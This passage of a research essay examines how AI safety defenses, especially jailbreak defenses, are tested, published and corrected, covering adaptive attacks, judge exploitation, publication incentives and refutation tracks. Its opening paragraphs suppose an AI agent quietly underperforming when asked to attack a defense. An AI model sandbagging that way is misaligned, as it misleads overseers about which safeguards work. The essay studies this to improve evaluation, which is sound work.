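Defenses without public code are the largest gap. An agent could try to rebuild a defense from its paper, but a failed attack might mean only that it had rebuilt the defense badly. Rebuilding is slow for people too. When Athalye and colleagues re-tested the ICLR 2018 defenses, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them, according to the 2019 guide. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask authors to release the exact model they tested and a single command that runs the whole defense, which would save later testers most of the work.

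Success would also be harder to measure for language models. An agent that attacks a jailbreak defense could exploit errors in the automated judge instead of breaking the defense, so people would have to check its apparent successes, as Nasr and colleagues did.

A failed attack by an agent is even weaker evidence, because the agent may not have tried hard. Re-testing a defense means trying to get past a safeguard, and a model trained to refuse harmful requests might refuse the job or make only a weak attempt. An open refusal would be obvious, but an agent that held back without saying so would make weak defenses look strong, and a register that accepted its results would list those defenses as "held".

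The 2019 guide suggests testing any new attack on defenses that people have already broken, which is a useful check. A re-testing service could include several of these in each batch without telling the agent which they were. If the agent failed to break them, its failures on the other defenses would be very weak evidence that those defenses work. If it succeeded, the service could record the defenses it didn't break as having withstood that agent, and reserve the label "held" for defenses that skilled people had also attacked.

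## How do publication incentives affect defense claims and corrections?

Researchers get a publication if a defense looks strong to reviewers, and they probably lose little if someone breaks it later. Many people in the field think this helps explain why so many claims fail and so few authors correct them. There is good evidence that weak tests get through review and that conferences have no routine way to correct a paper, but much less evidence that incentives cause the weak tests.

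### Before submission

Authors choose how to test their defenses, and they have a reason to report a low attack success rate on a familiar benchmark because it is easy to compare with results in earlier papers. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) blame the field's slow progress largely on a narrow focus on improving benchmark numbers in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*.

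Nasr and colleagues cite eight recent works that reuse fixed collections of known attacks, and they consider adaptive testing of language-model defenses worse than it was for image defenses a decade ago. The reason for this weak testing is less certain. Automated attacks on language models are slow, expensive and unreliable, so some authors may use old attacks because they lack the resources to run better ones.

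Authors also decide how hard to attack their own method. Nasr and colleagues think the people who propose a defense are often in the best position to find its weaknesses. But those people also have the most to lose from a successful attack, because it may keep their paper from being published. Nobody knows how often this leads them to test their defense less thoroughly than they could.

Weak tests could dominate the literature even if every author were honest. Suppose 100 teams each invent a defense with a fatal flaw, and half of them test hard enough to find it. Those 50 give up and the other 50 publish, so every published defense comes from a team that didn't test hard enough. This is conjecture too, since abandoned projects rarely leave a public record.

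### Do reviewers ask for too little or too much?

Critics often complain that reviewers accept defenses after weak tests. Schwinn and colleagues count more than 50 defenses that passed review at top machine-learning conferences and similar venues but were later bypassed by adaptive attacks.

The opposite complaint is that reviewers expect a defense to stop everything. *The Jailbreak Arms Race (And Why Defense Keeps Losing)*, an opinion post by a researcher, gives the example of a defense that blocks 95% of attacks. Its reviewers ask about the other 5%, then about an attack that came out two weeks ago, then about other models and kinds of input. An attack paper, by contrast, needs only one success on one model. The post also reports conversations with several researchers who left defense work because of this. This evidence is anecdotal, and rejected authors in every field complain about reviewers.

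Both complaints can be true, because a reviewer can ask for more tests without asking for stronger ones. Suppose a team tests its defense against fifteen existing attacks on six models, and a reviewer asks for three more existing attacks and two more models. Meeting that request takes a lot of work, but the team still won't have tested the defense against an attack designed for it.

Demanding reviewers may encourage weak tests. If they reject a paper that reports its defense fails 40% of the time, the authors have a reason to look for a test on which it fails only 2% of the time. The opinion post argues that a defense that stops 60% of known attacks and comes with an explanation of why it fails on the rest is worth more than one that stops 95% of attacks on a narrow benchmark.

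ICLR posts its reviews publicly, including those of many rejected papers, so a study could check much of this by comparing what reviewers asked of attack and defense papers and how often each kind was accepted. Nobody appears to have done such a study for safety defenses.

### Counting attack and defense papers

The best available counts of attack and defense papers come from Zhang (2026), *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*. Zhang classified the works cited in 16 systematizations of knowledge on AI security and privacy and removed duplicates. This left 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, or 1.24 attack papers per defense paper. The table shows how the ratio varies by where the papers appeared.

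| Where the cited papers appeared | Attack papers per defense paper |
|---|---|
| Security conferences and journals | 2.10 (189 to 90) |
| AI conferences and journals | 1.12 (332 to 297) |
| USENIX Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | 3.00 |
| CVPR (computer vision) | 4.64 |
| ICLR | 0.95 |
| ICML | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 |

In this sample, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading general machine-learning conferences, published more defense papers than attack papers. This is some evidence against the idea that defenses can't get published, at least there.

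These figures depend on which papers each survey cites, so they don't measure how many papers researchers write. With duplicates included, the 16 bibliographies contain 787 attack and 563 defense papers, a ratio of 1.40. The ratio falls to 1.10 without one survey about black-box attacks (172 attacks, 5 defenses) and rises to 1.92 without one about defenses with mathematical guarantees (19 attacks, 162 defenses).

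Zhang also counted papers in a separate group of ordinary surveys, where the average ratio was 2.15. Three of these cover jailbreak attacks and defenses. One from 2024 cites 53 attacks and 30 defenses. Of the two from 2026, one cites 25 attacks and 31 defenses, and the other cites 41 attacks and 8 defenses. (Some of the paper's totals are slightly off. Its text says 11 of the 16 systematizations cite more attacks than defenses, but its own list shows 12.)

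The sample is also a poor match for safety defenses. Only one of the 16 systematizations is about jailbreak defenses, and it cites more defenses than attacks. None is mainly about backdoors or unlearning. Under Zhang's definitions, a re-evaluation that breaks published defenses would probably count as an attack paper, so the "attack" total may include much of the work of checking defenses.

Even an accurate count of published attack and defense papers wouldn't show that reviewers favor attacks, because the count also depends on how many of each researchers submit. If researchers submit 300 attack papers and 100 defense papers, and reviewers accept 20% of each, the conference publishes 60 attacks and 20 defenses. This 3 to 1 ratio matches the submissions and might reflect researchers' interests, the difficulty of the work or the money available.

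### Are the standards unequal?

Zhang argues that novelty is easier to achieve with attacks than with defenses. Each new model gives researchers a new target, so using a known technique on it can count as a contribution. After the GPT models came out, for example, researchers published a surge of papers on membership inference (working out whether a particular text was in a model's training data), many with weak evaluations. A new defense has to survive attackers who adapt to it, which is harder to show.

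The other main asymmetry is in evaluation, because an attack paper claims that something can go wrong, while a defense paper implicitly claims that it won't. For example, some attacks reconstruct private training data from the updates a computer sends while helping to train a shared model. These attacks often work best when each update is based on a single example, which is unusual in practice. Researchers can still publish such an attack, but a defense has to work under realistic conditions too.

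Part of this difference comes from logic rather than unfair reviewing, because failed attacks can't prove that a defense is secure. Authors can make a narrower claim that is easier to support, such as that a filter withstands a skilled attacker for ten hours, but this only helps if reviewers will accept it.

One counterargument Zhang considers is that a field should understand threats before it tries to stop them, so a surplus of attack papers may be healthy. Zhang replies that researchers have mapped some threats for years, and that the gap widened between 2017 and 2022 when it should have narrowed. The claim about the gap depends on the same survey citations, so it is no stronger than they are. The argument about well-mapped threats seems better, because another attack of a familiar kind teaches little.

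The other counterargument is that there are enough defense papers but too few usable defenses. A method may slow a model down, reduce its quality or require new hardware, and companies may keep their best defenses private. Zhang partly agrees and wants more credit for engineering and maintenance as well as research, but adds that private defenses don't help the field learn what works. The paper leaves open which incentives would help.

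### Who checks the attack papers?

The reviewers who decide whether to publish a paper are mostly the same people who check its claims, and they miss many flaws. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) examined all 72 papers its team found on language models and security at leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two people independently checked each paper for nine common pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls present.

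One pitfall is not saying exactly which version of a model was tested. Another is drawing conclusions about a large commercial model from tests on a small open one. Evertz and colleagues showed that a model's resistance to jailbreaks can change with its version and with the numerical precision of its weights. An attack that "works on ChatGPT" may therefore fail a month later, and nobody can tell whether the original result was wrong or the company fixed the problem.

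A paper with a pitfall can still reach a correct conclusion, and some pitfalls are hard to avoid. The 72 papers also include defenses and tools for finding software bugs, so the study can't show whether attack papers are worse than defense papers.

Attack success is also easy to exaggerate. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that a user could paste in harmful text and ask the model to repeat it. The output would be harmful, but the "attack" would reveal nothing new. There is no agreed rule for excluding such cases.

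Defense researchers usually run old attacks on an undefended model for comparison, which provides some check on those attacks. If an attack barely works there, a careful reader will notice. But the researchers have little reason to point it out, since a weak attack makes their defense look good.

Critics sometimes correct themselves. One team reported that an image defense called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" wasn't robust, then found errors in its own experiments and revised its claims. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) cite this as an example of how a refutation can be wrong in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*. A register that had copied the first version would have been unfair to the defense's developers.

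### Releasing the code

Publishing code makes a defense easier to use and easier to break. Critics mostly test defenses whose code they can get, so authors who keep theirs private are less likely to face a re-test. Some may withhold code for that reason, but this is conjecture. Preparing code for others to use is also tedious and brings little credit.

Some conferences reward reproducible work through artifact review, in which volunteers check whether a paper's code is available, runs and gives the published results, then award badges. This review was still optional at many top security conferences in early 2026, according to *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*. Olszewski and colleagues studied AI security papers from 2013 to 2022 and found that only 20% of the code they tested gave the published results.

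Code release may be getting more common. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found usable code for 1,388 of 2,268 papers (61%) from four major security conferences between 2023 and 2025, compared with 40% in the older study. The comparison is rough because the older study covered only AI papers.

Artifact review can catch broken code and invented numbers, but it isn't designed to check whether a defense was tested against strong enough attacks. RepNoise, a safeguard meant to resist tampering, would presumably have passed artifact review, because its original results were accurate even though it broke under slightly different attacks.

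### After publication

Failed attacks are hard to publish, so the published record makes defenses look worse than they should. Even a successful attack, which is easier to publish, may not lead to a correction. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the largest machine-learning conferences generally have no editorial board that can remove a flawed paper, and no way for authors or trusted critics to attach a correction. No one can force authors to withdraw an accepted paper, and they rarely do so voluntarily. Journals can publish corrections and retract papers.

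Prizes can make corrections more awkward. "Privacy for Free", which won an Outstanding Paper award at ICML in 2022, claimed that compressing a training set into a small artificial one could protect people's data while keeping the trained model accurate. Carlini and two colleagues replied that the method gave no more privacy than a naive alternative, and that one of the proof's assumptions was stronger than the result it was meant to prove. Their reply was a separate preprint, which readers of the prizewinning paper could easily miss.

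InstaHide, another privacy defense, came second in the Bell Labs Prize. Carlini objected that its authors called it private without defining privacy, so nobody could prove it was broken. Authors can therefore risk less by making a vague claim than a precise one.

Critics who can't publish formally often turn to social media. Schaeffer and colleagues mention a researcher who found that a new training method had looked good only because its authors had set up the standard method badly. The researcher thought the field wouldn't value a paper about this, so they posted the finding on Twitter instead. Such cases show that some corrections never reach the literature, but not how many. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they rely partly on anecdotes and personal experience.

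A lack of resources is another obstacle to re-testing defenses. In February 2025, Schwinn and colleagues predicted that language-model defenses were unlikely to be re-tested on the scale that image defenses had been, because many researchers would lack the resources or incentive. Eight months later, Nasr and colleagues published attacks on twelve such defenses. The prediction was too pessimistic, but Nasr's team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so their work is little evidence that an ordinary university group could do the same.

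Preprints are easier to correct, but nobody has to explain the change. İlter explained the error in the estimate of fabricated citations, while Zloczower and colleagues gave no reason for replacing their paper's main claim.

### A track for refutations

Schaeffer and colleagues propose that conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR create a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Researchers could submit criticism of published papers, including their own. Reviewers would judge whether the criticism was rigorous, constructive and about something important, and the criticized authors could respond. The conference would link the critique to the original paper, as journals do with corrections.

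The name is deliberately broader than "reproducibility" because a result can be reproducible and still misleading. For example, several papers had predicted that AI models would rapidly get worse as they trained on text written by earlier models. Critics showed that this decline depended on throwing away all human-written data at each step. With a more realistic mixture of human and AI text, there was little or no decline.

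The proposal answers three main objections:

- Conferences already publish important critiques. A 2021 re-examination of reinforcement learning even won an award. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that such papers are harder to get accepted, because reviewers are often indifferent to the work under criticism and occasionally have ties to it.
- The track could attract petty or hostile submissions. They would reject papers that only quibble over details or criticize people instead of research.
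- Refutations can be wrong, as in the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" case. They suggest strict review, with several rounds of discussion if necessary.

The replies to the last two depend on finding careful reviewers, which is already difficult with NeurIPS receiving more than 27,000 submissions in 2025. The proposal also favors critiques of influential papers, so it would do little for the many obscure defenses that nobody has tested. Although it welcomes reproducibility studies, a track called "Refutations" isn't an obvious place to report that a defense survived, so it could worsen the bias against publishing failed attacks.

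Schaeffer and colleagues published the proposal in the NeurIPS 2025 position paper track, which accepted 40 of 496 candidate papers (NeurIPS, 2025). A panel at the conference discussed it alongside two other proposals (NeurIPS, *Strengthening the AI Research Ecosystem*). No major conference appears to have adopted it.

The nearest thing to a venue for retests of published defenses is a reproducibility track at NeurIPS 2026. It grew out of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which began in 2018. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* acknowledges that the field's emphasis on novelty doesn't reward reproducibility work, and says that failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations. The track therefore suits retests of defenses that held as well as those that broke.

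NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* has limited reach. A paper must first be accepted by the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), and it doesn't become part of the NeurIPS proceedings. The track covers studies of papers published since 2025, so a new test of the 2024 defense Circuit Breakers apparently wouldn't qualify. The call also doesn't commit NeurIPS to linking the original paper to the re-test.

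In May 2026, the journal TMLR announced a reproducibility certification for a paper that revisits a defense against malicious AI editing of people's photos (TMLR, 2026).

### Stricter tests and paid attackers

Conferences could require papers to test defenses with adaptive attacks. These attacks became standard in papers on image defenses within a few years, so reviewers and authors can evidently change their habits quickly. But many of the attacks were poor, and a rule that only required papers to include one would have passed most of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke.

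A better rule might require someone other than the authors to spend a fixed number of hours trying to break the defense. With so many submissions, a conference could probably apply this rule only to defense papers it had provisionally accepted.

Schwinn and colleagues want reviewers to value comparable results over record-breaking ones and to ask for tests against a broad set of well-documented attacks. This would make it easier to tell which of two defenses is better, but on its own it would again reward breadth of testing. Schwinn and colleagues still consider adaptive attacks crucial, so reviewers would need to ask for both kinds of test.

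Rando and colleagues suggest studying simpler problems, such as training a model to hide a key and testing whether an attack can extract it. No judge would then have to decide whether an answer is harmful. They acknowledge the risk that researchers get good at the simple problem while real attackers do something else. They would also have each paper state whether it aims to expose a real-world danger or to advance scientific understanding, so that reviewers can judge it by the right standard.

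Prizes pay people to attack defenses, whether or not they can publish the results. Nasr and colleagues offered prizes in their contest, and Anthropic offered them for attacks on its classifiers. Organizers can also count failed attempts, which ordinary papers almost never report.

Sponsors of contests to break defenses choose which defenses to test and how much to pay, and a company benefits if its own product survives. Contestants can also miss attacks that outside experts find, as happened with Anthropic's two-stage filter. A conference or public funder could offer prizes for breaking defenses chosen at random from recent papers, and publish every serious attempt, including the failures.
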